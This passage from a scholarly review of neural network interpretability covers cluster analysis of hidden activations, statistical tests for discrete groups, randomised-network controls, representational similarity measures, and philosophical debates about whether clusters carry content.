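The two front vowels share "e" and "i", and the two back vowels share "o" and "u". Other letters accounted for at most 0.1% of the spellings of any of the ten vowels, so counts like these would also separate most vowels from consonants.

Rosenberg then reduced the full table to a few factors, as with the hidden activations, and used them to predict the textbook values for tongue position. The correlation was 0.95 for place and 0.79 for height, compared with 0.96 for both from the hidden units. Place could therefore be recovered almost fully without a network. Rosenberg suggested that height might depend on several letters at once, information that single-letter counts lack but the network's seven-letter window could supply. If so, height should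 also be harder to recover from a network given only one letter at a time.

But the evidence that the network added something about height is weak. The spelling analysis used four factors, and with ten vowels, four columns of random numbers would explain 44% of the variance on average. The spelling factors explained 62% of the variance in height, which was not statistically significant. Ten vowels are also too few to be confident that the hidden units did better. The network was still useful for studying English. Rosenberg counted the spellings only after seeing its clusters, and knew of no earlier description of the regularity.

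### Word classes from counting neighbours

Elman's categories can also be found without a network. Finch and Chater (1992), in *Bootstrapping Syntactic Categories*, started from a test used by linguists, in which two words probably belong to the same class if one can replace the other in a sentence. To apply this idea statistically, they took 40 million words from internet discussion groups. For each of the 1,000 most common words, they counted how often each of the 150 most common words appeared immediately before it, two words before it, immediately after it and two words after it. This gave 600 counts per word.

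Finch and Chater wanted a measure that ignored how common a word was, so they compared words by Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each count with its rank before calculating the correlation. If one word has counts of 200, 50, 10 and 0 for four neighbours and a rarer word has 19, 6, 1 and 0, the ranks are identical and the correlation is 1. If someone replaced each occurrence of a word at random with one of two new words, the new words should come out as similar even if one appeared far more often. This resembles Elman's experiment in which "zog" replaced "man".

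Hierarchical clustering of these correlations produced branches for nouns, verbs, adjectives, pronouns, prepositions and other classes. Smaller branches grouped words by meaning, such as countries, computing terms, and pairs like "finally" and "eventually". After excluding a few items with no clear class, such as single letters, Finch and Chater judged fewer than 5% of the words to be in the wrong branch. But they had named each branch after its most common class, so this figure measures how uniform the branches were, not how well they matched classes fixed in advance.

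They then replaced words with codes for their classes and clustered short sequences of these codes, which recovered groups resembling noun phrases and verb phrases. They thought Elman's method would not extend to realistic language, because predicting the next word would become too difficult and learning too slow. Language models have since learned to predict the next word in realistic language, but the counts were enough to find word classes in real text.

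One objection is that this is circular, because linguists define word classes by where words can occur. Redington, Chater and Finch (1998), in *Distributional Information*, replied that a linguist can ask speakers whether a sentence is acceptable and already knows the classes of the other words in it, whereas a child has only a noisy sample of speech and starts without any classes. In a large collection of speech to children, they found that neighbouring words were a powerful cue to word class, though probably not the only one that children use. According to *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, the same techniques worked for Chinese.

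### Does the analysis then describe only the data?

Clustering a network's hidden activations yields linguistic classes, but so does clustering statistics taken directly from text. Thornton drew the sweeping conclusion from Finch and Chater's work that analyses like Elman's "do not primarily tell us anything about the networks in question" but describe the environment in which the networks were trained. If so, the hoped-for link between connectionist and symbolic descriptions would be a roundabout way of doing statistics on text.

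A network could learn classes that are present in its data, but their presence doesn't guarantee that it will. The two exclusive-or networks, for example, grouped the same four inputs differently, and nobody could tell from the inputs which grouping a particular network had. Similarly, if Elman had trained a network on the same stream of words to output only the number of letters in each word, the task would not have required it to separate nouns from verbs.

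Thornton partly concedes this, saying that Finch and Chater showed that Elman's network was "sampling the relevant statistic", and so gave a theory of what the network computes without saying how. But that the network samples this statistic is already a fact about the network. A thermometer's reading depends on the surrounding air, and it also shows that the thermometer responds to temperature. Similarly, a network whose hidden activity varies with word class carries information about word class, wherever the classes come from. It therefore meets the minimum condition for representing them, although only an intervention can show whether it uses them.

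Thornton's argument is stronger against the claim that the network invented its categories. Elman's sentence templates had built the categories into the text, so their separation into branches is weak evidence that networks tend to organise knowledge into discrete classes. Finding a grouping in the hidden activations that simple statistics of the data do not reproduce would be more informative, and vowel height might be such a grouping.

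Thornton also recognised that the evidence came from one domain and one type of network. Thornton did not regard the result as purely negative, because if natural categories in general rest on statistical regularities, finding those regularities would be a large part of explaining concepts.

### Groups without gaps

A cluster tree cannot show that hidden states fall into discrete groups with gaps between them, because the same procedure also produces a tree from random numbers. Similarly, an algorithm set to find two groups will return two even if no gap separates them.

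Suppose a researcher records one hidden unit's activation for eight inputs. In the table, "spread" is the sum of the squared distances between each value and its group's mean.

| Activations | Spread, one group | Spread, two groups | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 4.2 times |
| Separated: 0.10, 0.13, 0.17, 0.20, 0.70, 0.73, 0.77, 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.012 | 63 times |

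Splitting the even values in half removes about three-quarters of the spread, although there is no real division to find. This is what happens with any evenly filled range. The gap statistic, which Robert Tibshirani, Guenther Walther and Trevor Hastie introduced in 2001, allows for this by comparing the data with artificial data that have no clusters:

Gap(*k*) = average of log *W*\*ₖ − log *W*ₖ

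Here *W*ₖ is the spread with *k* groups, and *W*\*ₖ is the spread for random values drawn evenly from the same range. If a fourfold reduction is typical of the random sets, going from one group to two raises the gap statistic by 0.05 for the evenly spread values and 2.76 for the separated ones. In practice the random sets should be the same size as the real one, because small samples contain accidental gaps, and splitting them often reduces the spread more than fourfold. The usual rule is to choose the smallest number of groups for which adding another does not raise the statistic by more than its sampling error.

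The dip test, which J. A. and P. M. Hartigan published in 1985, checks whether the values have more than one peak. It finds the single-peaked distribution closest to the data and measures the largest difference between the two cumulative curves, which give the proportion of values up to each point. The dip is 0.06 for the evenly spaced values, the lowest possible for eight different numbers, and 0.21 for the separated values, close to the maximum of 0.25. The test works in one dimension, so a researcher with 80 hidden units must first choose a line through activation space. If they choose the line that best separates two groups, they will often find a large dip by chance. Repeating the same search on the random data shows how large a dip to expect from chance alone.

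A third check is to repeat the clustering on random subsets of the inputs. If the researcher drops 0.1 and 0.2 from the even values, the best division moves from just below 0.5 to just above it, so 0.5 changes groups. Dropping any two of the separated values leaves the division where it was. The adjusted Rand index, a common measure of agreement between two clusterings, counts the pairs of items that are together in both or apart in both, and corrects for chance so that identical clusterings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. *HOLE* (2025), which tracks how groups of activations merge as the distance threshold rises, repeats its analysis with different samples of inputs to check that the conclusions hold. But stable clusters may still have no gap between them, because thousands of evenly spread values would be divided near the middle every time.

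Some clustering methods test for gaps directly. Density-peak clustering finds regions where many profiles lie close together, and separates two of them only if there is a sparse region in between. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) compares it with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. A probe can succeed if a boundary has most of one class on each side, even if the classes touch along it. A successful probe is therefore evidence that the activations carry information about the classes, but not that the activations form discrete groups.

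### Eight codes for a video model

The risk of imposing discreteness is greatest when the method's output is discrete by design. Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, studied V-JEPA 2, a video model that learns by predicting the missing parts of a video in its own internal code instead of in pixels. Liu kept the model's weights fixed and attached a quantiser, a component that replaces each activation vector **z** with the nearest of a set of learned code vectors **e**ₖ:

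code = the *k* that minimises ‖**z** − **e**ₖ‖

Liu allowed eight codes, so the quantiser had to output one of eight symbols whatever **z** was. Liu trained it on 75,264 vectors from 48 short videos of archery, bowling, kite flying, high jumping and marching. Under two of the three settings Liu tried, the quantiser gave nearly all the vectors the same code. Liu adopted the third setting, under which the quantiser used five of the eight codes.

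Liu labelled each video with its most frequent code. Code 5 was the most common label for every action, covering essentially all the archery and high-jump videos, about 90% of the bowling and kite-flying videos, and about 70% of the marching videos. Liu compared three pairs of actions, found statistically significant differences in all of them, and concluded that V-JEPA 2 contains discoverable symbolic structure. The reported mutual information between code and action was 0.036 bits for two pairs and 0.117 bits for marching and archery. These figures match the code frequencies only if calculated with natural logarithms. In bits, they are about 0.05 and 0.17, and the maximum for two actions is 1 bit.

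These differences also rest on only about ten videos per action, so the 10% of bowling videos with another code is one video. Liu's significance tests treated patches of the same video as independent observations, which Liu acknowledges is a problem. A label-shuffling test avoids this problem, but Liu left it for future work. In that test, the researcher keeps the codes unchanged, randomly reassigns the action labels to the videos many times, and counts how often the shuffled labels fit the codes at least as well as the real ones.

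Of about 20 archery and marching videos, three had a code other than 5, and all three showed marching. If the labels were random, all three would fall under the same action 21% of the time. Each of the other comparisons had only one such video, which had to fall under one action or the other, so those results are no evidence of a difference.

As a baseline, Liu fed random noise through the whole system, which gave almost no mutual information. Liu reports that the real videos exceeded this by factors of millions, but those factors are the measured information divided by 10⁻⁸, a constant added to avoid dividing by zero. The baseline also cannot show whether the quantiser is dividing a smooth range of activations. Liu argues that any structure must have come from V-JEPA 2 because its weights were fixed. Fixing the weights prevents the model from adapting to the quantiser, but the quantiser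 can still draw boundaries where there are no gaps, as Liu accepts when discussing limitations. Liu suggests estimating the density of the activations before quantising them, which would address the problem directly. Liu also interprets the results as graded differences within a shared region, not as separate categories, which would mean that the eight discrete codes describe states of V-JEPA 2 that are not themselves discrete.

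### Untrained networks and shuffled labels

Shuffling labels can rule out chance as the explanation for a match between activations and categories, but it cannot show that training produced the match. Each unit in an untrained network adds up its inputs with random weights, so similar inputs tend to produce similar activation profiles, and groups in the input can survive several layers. To find out what training contributed, a researcher can run the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. For Elman's network, this would mean feeding the stream of words to untrained copies and clustering the average profiles.

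*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a formal test. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions using the standard statistics of the time. In the test, the researcher chooses a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculates it for the trained network and for *B* randomised copies. The *p*-value is

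*p* = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.01. The same test would work for clusters, using the adjusted Rand index between the clusters and known categories as the score.

*Dead Salmons* applies the test to probes on BERT, a language model from 2018, using 100 randomised copies. When the probes classified film reviews as positive or negative, every layer of the trained model did better than chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised copies. When they classified parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The other layers still carried information about parts of speech, but much of it was available from the identity of each word and had survived the random layers. A trained network may well use such information,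 so the test addresses only where the structure came from.

Another experiment tested for geographic information in a small language model, Pythia-160M. The randomised copies kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors the model first uses to encode each word, and had random weights only in the later layers. A probe could already predict the latitude and longitude of places from the embeddings, explaining about 45% of the variance. This fell to 38% after the random layers but rose slightly after the trained ones, and the difference was clear by the final layers. The later layers had therefore learned something about location, but far less than a comparison with guessing would have suggested.

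The choice of what to randomise determines what the comparison tests. Randomising one layer's weights tests that layer's contribution. Applying a random rotation to activation space preserves all Euclidean distances, and therefore any cluster tree based on them, so it tests only claims about particular units.

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) used probes to predict the chemical properties of 32,054 molecules from the activations of a network trained to design molecules. The probes did almost as well on an untrained network. For drug-likeness, they scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained one, and the trained network's advantage was at most 0.036 on any property. Yet only the trained network could design good molecules. Training had clearly changed the network in ways the probes did not detect, so their success was not evidence that it had learned chemistry.

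Agreement between networks needs the same control. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) looks for dimensions that many image-recognition networks share, and includes untrained versions of 79 designs. The untrained networks shared dimensions with one another far more than expected by chance, presumably because they all processed the same images, but these dimensions differed strongly from those the trained networks shared. Finding the same structure in several networks therefore doesn't show that they learned it, which generalizes Verschure's point about NETtalk.

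Some structure depends on training. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched three language models for 175 features that can be read from small sets of individual dimensions. In versions with random weights, the same search found none of the features in two models and 11 in the third. An open-ended search for other features found only one in the random versions, and its words had nothing obvious in common. The study used one random version of each model, which is too few to formally test any single feature, but chance is unlikely to explain why so few of the 175 appeared.

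## Whether a cluster is something the network represents

A cluster of activation profiles can result from training and be clearly separated from others, yet still be only a researcher's way of sorting the network's states. Philosophers argued for much of the 1990s about what more is needed for the network to represent something with such a cluster, often using NETtalk as the example.

### Cluster trees and competence theories

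A competence theory, in the sense Clark discussed in 1990, describes what many different algorithms for a task have in common. The nearest connectionist counterpart is a cluster tree with labelled branches, because NETtalk networks with different starting weights had much the same tree.

A classical program for parsing English looks up its rules of grammar, whereas NETtalk has no access to its cluster tree. The researcher draws the tree after training, often from averages that match no state the network ever enters, and then names the branches. No event in the network corresponds to the point where the vowel and consonant branches join. If the network represents vowels, it must do so through its activation profiles, and the tree is only a guide to how those profiles are arranged.

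This difference matters for the mathematician James Franklin's claim, in *How a neural net grows symbols* (1996), that clusters are discrete entities with all the properties of symbols. They can form hierarchies, since a cluster of cat experiences may lie inside a larger cluster of animal experiences. However, Franklin proposed building a clustering algorithm into the system to label each input, so that rules could use the labels. He compared an ordinary trained network to a thermometer, which responds reliably to its surroundings but cannot separate out part of its ability and reuse it elsewhere. When a researcher clusters NETtalk's profiles, the researcher can use the labels, but nothing in the network does.

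### Content as position in activation space

The philosopher Paul Churchland held that a concept is a region of the activation space, and that two concepts are similar in meaning if their regions are close together. This view is known as state-space semantics. Churchland illustrated it with a space of faces, whose dimensions were properties that affect how alike two faces look, such as the width of the nose. He drew the space with three dimensions but thought the real human version probably had at least twenty. The view fits some facts about people, such as that they recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one and treat some members of a category as more typical than others.

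Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in their 1992 book *Holism* that a position means something only relative to a set of axes. Two people would have the same concept only if it had the same position in the same space, and two spaces are the same only if their dimensions are. Brains and networks differ in how many units they have and in what each unit responds to. In an 80-unit NETtalk the profile for "t" is a list of 80 numbers, and in a 120-unit version it is a list of 120, so the distance between the two profiles is undefined. Saying that the dimensions of the two spaces have the same meaning would assume the kind of claim the theory was supposed to explain. Fodor and Lepore also thought that Churchland's view made the meaning of each concept depend on all the others. If two people differed in one concept, they would then differ in all of them and could never share a thought.

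### Comparing networks by their distances

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that nobody needs to match the axes. A researcher can run the same *m* inputs through both networks, measure the Euclidean distance between every pair of profiles within each network, and correlate the two lists of *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances:

similarity(*X*, *Y*) = correlation of *d*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) with *d*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ), over all pairs *i* < *j*

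Here *x*ᵢ is the profile that input *i* produces in network *X*, and *y*ᵢ is the profile it produces in *Y*. Shifting, rotating or reflecting either space leaves the distances unchanged, and stretching one evenly leaves the correlation unchanged. Laakso and Cottrell considered comparing cluster trees instead, but knew of no accepted way to measure the similarity of two trees.

Suppose network A has two hidden units, network B has three, and both classify colours.

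| Colour | Profile in A | Profile in B |
|---|---|---|
| red | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.8, 0.2) |
| purple | (0.6, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.7, 0.4) |
| green | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.8) |

In A, red is 0.50 from purple, purple is 0.64 from green, and red is 1.13 from green. The same distances in B are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.88, and the correlation between the two lists is 0.95. If purple and green changed places in B, the correlation would be −0.96. In a longer paper in 2000, Laakso and Cottrell compared only the rank order of the distances. A and B would then match perfectly, because the shortest distance in both is between red and purple and the longest is between red and green.

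Laakso and Cottrell's own networks learned to label 627 colour samples as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they likened to the senses of different species. One encoding gave the intensity of the reflected light at 12 wavelengths as decimals, another wrote the same numbers in binary, and a third turned each number into a bump of activity across five units. The fourth gave only each sample's number in a list, from 001 to 627. The list was in order of colour, so a network could still learn the labels.

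In the first experiment, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each encoding, all with three hidden units. Networks with the same encoding correlated at 0.87 or better. Those with different encodings of the light correlated at over 0.8, and the list-number networks correlated somewhat less well with the others. The second experiment used two encodings and varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, networks with the same encoding had an average correlation of 0.93, whatever their size. Distances in the hidden layers correlated at only 0.23 and 0.33 with distances between the encoded samples, so the hidden layers had not simply copied the input.

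These results resolve the worry about different numbers of units. The evidence about different senses is weaker. The three encodings of the light were similar before any training, with correlations of about 0.6 between the binary version and the other two, and nearly 1 between those two. The list numbers were almost unrelated to the light encodings, which makes them a better test. In the second experiment, the hidden layers of networks trained on list numbers had a correlation of only about 0.3 with those of networks trained on light. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the most likely reason. Even so, these networks had learned to give the same labels with hidden layers that were arranged quite differently.

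A high correlation can also come from grouping alone. Two networks might each put all the samples of one colour at a single point, but arrange their five points independently. About a fifth of all pairs would then have a distance of zero in both networks. If the standard deviation of the remaining distances is a quarter of their average, the expected correlation is about 0.76, even though the distances between different colours in one network are unrelated to those in the other.

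*Representation in Neural Networks* (Townsend, 2023) addressed this by extending the method to compare the relations between categories directly. In networks that classified faces, these relations varied from one network to another and did not always reflect any intuitive similarity between faces. Networks that classified colours were much more consistent, and their arrangement of the colours matched human judgements. Townsend took the colour results as support for the theory that a network represents a domain as a map does, through relations among its states that mirror those among the things represented. The face results suggest that successful training does not always produce such a map.

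### Similar distances, different contents

Churchland welcomed Laakso and Cottrell's method as a decisive answer to the objection. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that the method did not address it. The axes in Churchland's drawing of the face space stand for properties of faces, while the axes of an activation space stand for units. The method may show that two systems with different numbers of units are in similar states, but showing that those states have similar contents requires a further argument.

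Fodor and Lepore give the example of a person who places rocks on scales of hardness, colour and weight. A second person agrees about all three but also has a scale for how animate things are, and thinks rocks are more animate than turtles. The first person's space fits unchanged inside the second's, yet Fodor and Lepore doubt that the two have similar concepts of a rock.

They also doubted that similarity of meaning could replace sameness of meaning. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is a lot like being dead, but a theory of meaning must not count "Nixon is dead" as true of a Nixon in a coma. Similar things are similar only in certain respects, and people often care about how they differ, as a diamond buyer does when offered a good imitation.

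In the later version of his theory, Churchland held that causal links to the environment help to fix content, along with position in the space. Fodor and Lepore objected that if a link to red things is enough to give one dimension its meaning, then a link to dogs should be enough to give the concept of a dog its meaning, and the concept's position contributes nothing to that meaning.

The method depends on information from outside the networks, because the researcher has to specify which profile in one network matches which in the other, usually by pairing profiles produced by the same input. The distances 0.50, 0.64 and 1.13 alone do not show that the profiles stand for colours, since a network for three musical notes could have the same distances.

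Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues give a practical case of this in *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*. Neuroscientists use this analysis, a descendant of Laakso and Cottrell's method, to compare networks with brains. The team trained networks on photographs in which a single added pixel gave away the category. The networks learned to rely on the pixel and failed when it was missing. In one condition, categories that produced similar responses in a visual area of the macaque brain had pixels placed near each other. The networks trained on these images matched recordings from that area as well as normally trained networks did. With other pixel arrangements, the similarity score fell. The score did not reveal that the monkeys and the networks were responding to different features of the images.

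Minyoung Huh and colleagues used similar comparisons in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) to argue that big models trained on different data are converging on one geometry. They checked whether an item's nearest neighbours in one model were also its nearest neighbours in another. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of vision models given matching pictures, even though the two kinds of model had no type of input in common. But the agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of the neighbours still differed.

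It is also unclear how much a high score reveals about a model. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) describes simulations in which Han and colleagues used the activations of a known network as data and looked for the candidate network that fitted them best. One of their measures was centred kernel alignment, which compares the similarities between inputs in two systems and is now common for large models. It ranked the right network first when that network was among the candidates. When it was not, the measure could not reliably distinguish data from a transformer from data from a convolutional network, a design made for images, even under ideal conditions with no noise in the data. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists whether similar representations lead to similar behaviour as one of its basic questions.

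### Clusters as vehicles of content

Connectionists were often vague about what in a network does the representing. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, complained that Clark's book on connectionism used "representation" throughout without saying which parts of a network represent, when in training they begin to, or how they could misrepresent. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, gave a definite answer to each question and developed those answers further in a 2007 article, *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*.

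Philosophers call the state that carries a content its vehicle, as ink marks are the vehicle of a written sentence. Shea argued that the vehicles in a hidden layer are clusters. The usual alternative was to give each hidden unit its own content, based on the inputs that activate it. Shea thought this led to long, arbitrary lists of features. This method would also give contents to a network with random weights, whose units also respond to some inputs more than others.

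Shea's argument starts from the fact that trained networks often give correct answers for inputs they have never received. A list of the training examples and their answers could not explain this. The explanation in terms of clusters has four conditions:

1. The network correctly classifies inputs that differ from all its training examples.
2. Their activation profiles fall into clusters that the training examples had already formed.
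3. They do so because they share some property with the training examples in the same cluster.
4. That property is relevant to the task.

Shea concludes that the cluster represents the property when all four conditions hold. The cluster explains why the network treats a new input like certain old ones, but only the shared property explains why doing so gives the right answer. A cluster's content is that the current input has the property its members share, provided that the property also distinguishes them from the members of other clusters and is relevant to what the outputs represent.

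In NETtalk, one cluster would mean roughly "this is a vowel". If the profile for a consonant in an unfamiliar word fell among the vowels, the network would be misrepresenting the consonant and would usually mispronounce it. Representation begins when training has formed the clusters. Shea counts only inputs that the network classifies correctly after training, so the groups that untrained networks inherit from their input, described in the previous section, do not qualify by themselves.

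Shea also illustrates failure with an often-told story about a network for spotting camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network did well until its designers tried new pictures. In the original set, all the photographs with tanks were taken in the morning and all those without tanks in the afternoon, and the network had learned to detect the difference in light. On Shea's account, its hidden states tracked a real property of the photographs that was irrelevant to the task.

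The theory offers a better reply to Fodor and Lepore than Churchland's. Two networks with different numbers of units can sort inputs into the same clusters, and the clusters then have the same contents. The distances only identify the clusters and are not part of their content. Shea takes a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's test as good evidence of shared content when both networks have clusters and produce the same outputs for the same inputs. A low score doesn't rule out shared content, because the same clusters may be arranged differently. The colour networks that matched at only 0.3 may have the same clusters, but Laakso and Cottrell did not test for this.

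In the stronger of Shea's two versions, every profile within a cluster counts as the same state, just as a digital computer treats a range of voltages as 0. That would make clusters discrete in the way symbols must be. Shea accepts that the comparison is inexact, because the next layer may respond to differences within a cluster, and a finer description would then have to include those differences.

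In Bullinaria's reading network, the profiles for "give" and "gibe" were close together, but the network pronounced their vowels differently. This is also a problem for Shea, who chooses clusters because a network treats nearby profiles alike. Shea suggests measuring the distance between profiles by how differently they affect the next layer. For two profiles *x* and *y*, the difference in the next layer's total inputs is *W*(*x* − *y*), where *W* is the matrix of outgoing weights. If a unit in the next layer has weights of 5 and 0.1 from two hidden units, a difference of 0.2 in the first hidden unit changes its input by 1, while a difference of 0.9 in the second changes it by only 0.09. Clusters based on these effects would better show what the network treats as the same, but they might differ from the clusters in the published trees.

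A clear cluster can still have uncertain content. Rosenberg's front vowels share a tongue position, but they also share the letters "e" and "i". Shea's definition seems to favour tongue position, because it is part of what defines a vowel, whereas the letter is only evidence of the sound. A critic could reply that the network received only letters, so its cluster represents a fact about spelling. Testing the network on new words in which other letters spell front vowels, or "e" and "i" spell other vowels, would help to decide between the two readings.

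Finally, none of Shea's four conditions requires an intervention. A new word's profile might fall among the vowels while some other aspect of the profile produces the correct answer. An experimenter could check by moving the profile. If the cluster determines the answer, a move within it should leave the pronunciation mostly unchanged, and a move into another cluster should make the network treat the word as having that cluster's property. Shea's argument gives good reason to expect these results in networks that meet the conditions, but it is an inference to the best explanation, and none of the cluster analyses it relies on included such a test.

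### The argument that there are no separate beliefs

The philosophers Ramsey, Stich and Garon drew the opposite lesson from the same networks, arguing in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) that if human memory works like certain distributed networks, then people do not have beliefs. Eliminativism is the view that beliefs and desires, as people ordinarily think of them, don't exist.

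Their first premise is that everyday explanations of behaviour treat a belief as a separate state that has a meaning and causes other thoughts and actions. A person can learn one new fact without any change to their other beliefs. Someone who has two reasons to leave a party may leave because of only one of them, and there is supposed to be a fact about which reason it was.

The second premise is that some networks contain nothing of the kind. Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network to judge whether 16 statements such as "dogs have fur" were true. It stored them all in the same weights, each of which helped to store many statements. They then trained another network on the same statements plus one more. Its weights differed throughout from the first network's, and no separate part of them held the added statement. It also made no sense to ask which stored statement had caused a particular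 answer, since all of them were involved each time. If people's memories are like this, nothing in their heads fits the everyday description of a belief.

Clusters partly answer this argument. The second premise is about the weights, but a single set of weights can produce activation profiles that fall into well-separated groups. These groups can be discrete, have a meaning and affect the output, even though every unit takes part in all of them. But an activation profile lasts only while the network is processing an input, whereas people keep their beliefs while they are asleep. A cluster is therefore at best like a thought someone is currently having, and the rest of the time only the shared weights remain.

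Clark rejected the first premise instead. On this view, saying that someone believes something describes a broad pattern in what they do and say, which may depend on many different mechanisms. In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark doubted that a region of one network's activation space would ever stand for something as familiar as a mouse eating sesame seeds. Clark thought that such contents belonged to whole organisms, which have many networks working on different parts of a task. If so, failing to find separate beliefs inside a network does not show that beliefs don't exist.

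Clark did not want to count everything that behaves like a believer as one, such as a robot that looks up every response in an enormous table. His account therefore also required a creature with concepts to be able to judge that it has misapplied one in the past, and to have conscious experiences involving them. Stich replied that his cat probably could not meet the first requirement, although much of his family would insist that the cat had beliefs. He thought that philosophers on both sides, including himself, had been guessing what ordinary people mean by "belief" when they should have run experiments to find out.

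Shea also answered eliminativism by pointing out that the contents researchers had found in clusters were familiar ones, such as vowels, nouns and colours. Critics could say that researchers had looked only for familiar categories, and Shea agreed that the question needed more study. But these contents are much simpler than beliefs. A cluster that means "this is a vowel" has no separate parts for "this" and "vowel", so the network cannot reuse "vowel" in another representation. Shea accepted that the account does not extend to concepts, which people can recombine.

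## Reading discrete contents from single units

Shea assigned contents to clusters across a whole hidden layer, partly because a list of the inputs that activate one unit tends to be long and arbitrary. In the 1990s a group at the University of Alberta found hidden units for which the list was short. These units had a few separate levels of activation, and some levels corresponded to familiar properties such as "or" and "if ... then".

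### The band method

Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues (1995), in *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands*, worked with an unusual kind of processing element called a value unit. A unit with an S-shaped activation function comes on when its total input is high enough, and stays on for anything higher. A value unit has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) function, so it comes on only when its total input is close to a particular value μ:

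activation = exp[−π(total input − μ)²]

A value unit's activation is 1 when its total input equals μ, 0.46 when the input is 0.5 away in either direction, and 0.04 when it is 1 away. One value unit can compute exclusive-or without hidden units. If μ and both weights are 1, the total is 1 when exactly one statement is true, and the activation is 1. When neither or both are true, the total is 0 or 2, and the activation is 0.04.

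In *Artificial Neural Networks and Music*, a chapter of a later book, Michael Dawson argues that this tuning makes value units easier to interpret. A value unit responds to a particular combination of input features, whereas an S-shaped unit responds whenever enough features are present.

The method has five steps:

1. Train a network of value units on the task.
2. Freeze the weights, present every training pattern again, and record the activation of each hidden unit.
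3. Draw a jittered density plot for each hidden unit. Each pattern is a dot whose horizontal position is the unit's activation. The vertical position is random and only keeps the dots from covering one another.
4. Look for bands, which are narrow ranges of activation that contain many dots and have gaps between them.
5. For each band, find the definite features, meaning the input properties that all its patterns share.

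A unary definite feature is an input that has the same value for every pattern in the band. A binary definite feature is a pair of inputs whose values are always equal or always opposite. Gunay (2000) explains that a researcher can identify both from simple statistics. Suppose a band contains only the patterns (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). The first input has a mean of 1, so it is a unary feature. The other two have a correlation of −1, so they form a binary feature.

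These definitions miss any property that depends on three or more inputs at once. They also count properties that are common throughout the data set, although a shared property is informative only if patterns outside the band often lack it. Dawson and Medler (1996), in *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning*, trained a network with four hidden value units to sort 8,124 descriptions of mushrooms into edible and inedible. One band had more than a dozen definite features, including a white veil, but about 97% of the mushrooms in that data set have a white veil, so this feature is almost no help in working out what the band contributes.

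### A network for logic problems

Berkeley and colleagues applied the method to a task from William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen's 1991 textbook *Connectionism and the Mind*. The network received 576 simple arguments, each with two premises and a conclusion, such as "If A then B; A; therefore B". The arguments used four letters, any of which could be negated, and the first premise joined two of them with "or", "if ... then" or "not both ... and". Fourteen input units encoded the argument, ten hidden units processed it, and three output units indicated the type of argument and whether it was valid.

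Most of the bands had definite features. The clearest case Berkeley describes is hidden unit 8, whose three bands matched the three connectives exactly:

| Band | Arguments | Mean activation | Connective in the first premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 192 | 0.03 | or |
| B | 192 | 0.11 | if ... then |
| C | 192 | 0.82 | not both ... and |

Berkeley calls the bands distinct and clearly separate, and every argument is in the correct band. But the arguments could be sorted perfectly even if there were no gap between the bands. The means of bands A and B are only 0.08 apart, and Berkeley doesn't report how widely the activations in each band are spread.

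It also matters whether the output units respond differently to 0.03 and 0.11. If the connection to an output unit has a weight of 1, the difference changes that unit's total input by 0.08, which would lower its activation from 1 to 0.98 at most. With a weight of 5, the activation could fall from 1 to 0.60. Unit 8 might therefore work as a detector of three connectives or only of "not both ... and", depending on its outgoing weights.

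Because the activation function is bell-shaped, similar activations can come from widely separated total inputs. Activations of 0.03 and 0.11 correspond to total inputs about 1.06 and 0.84 away from μ. These inputs are 0.22 apart if they lie on the same side of μ and 1.9 apart if they lie on opposite sides. Plotting the total inputs instead of the activations, an option that *Observing Hidden Unit Activations* describes, would show which is the case. However, a gap between the inputs would not affect the rest of the network, since the unit passes on only its activation.

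The designers had already encoded the connectives in two of the input units, so unit 8 did not derive them itself. Hidden unit 3 combined its inputs in a less obvious way. Its band of 456 arguments near zero activation had no definite feature. Berkeley and colleagues often found such bands near zero and concluded that they collect the patterns to which the unit does not respond. In a band of 86 arguments, with a median activation of 0.99, the first letter of the first premise reappeared in the conclusion and the second letter reappeared in the second premise. A band of 12, at 0.81, had these features and several others, including the connective "or". The argument "Not A or B; B; therefore A" fits this description. The published counts for the three bands add up to 554, which leaves 22 arguments unaccounted for.

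Berkeley and colleagues then looked at combinations of bands across all ten hidden units. Every valid argument of the form called modus ponens ("If A then B; A; therefore B") produced the same combination. It included band B of unit 8, for "if ... then", and the featureless band of unit 3. They pooled the definite features of the ten bands and compared them with the textbook rule, which has five conditions:

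- The connective is "if ... then".
- The first letter of the first premise is the letter in the second premise.
- The second letter of the first premise is the letter in the conclusion.
- The first letter and the second premise are both negated or both not negated.
- The second letter and the conclusion are both negated or both not negated.

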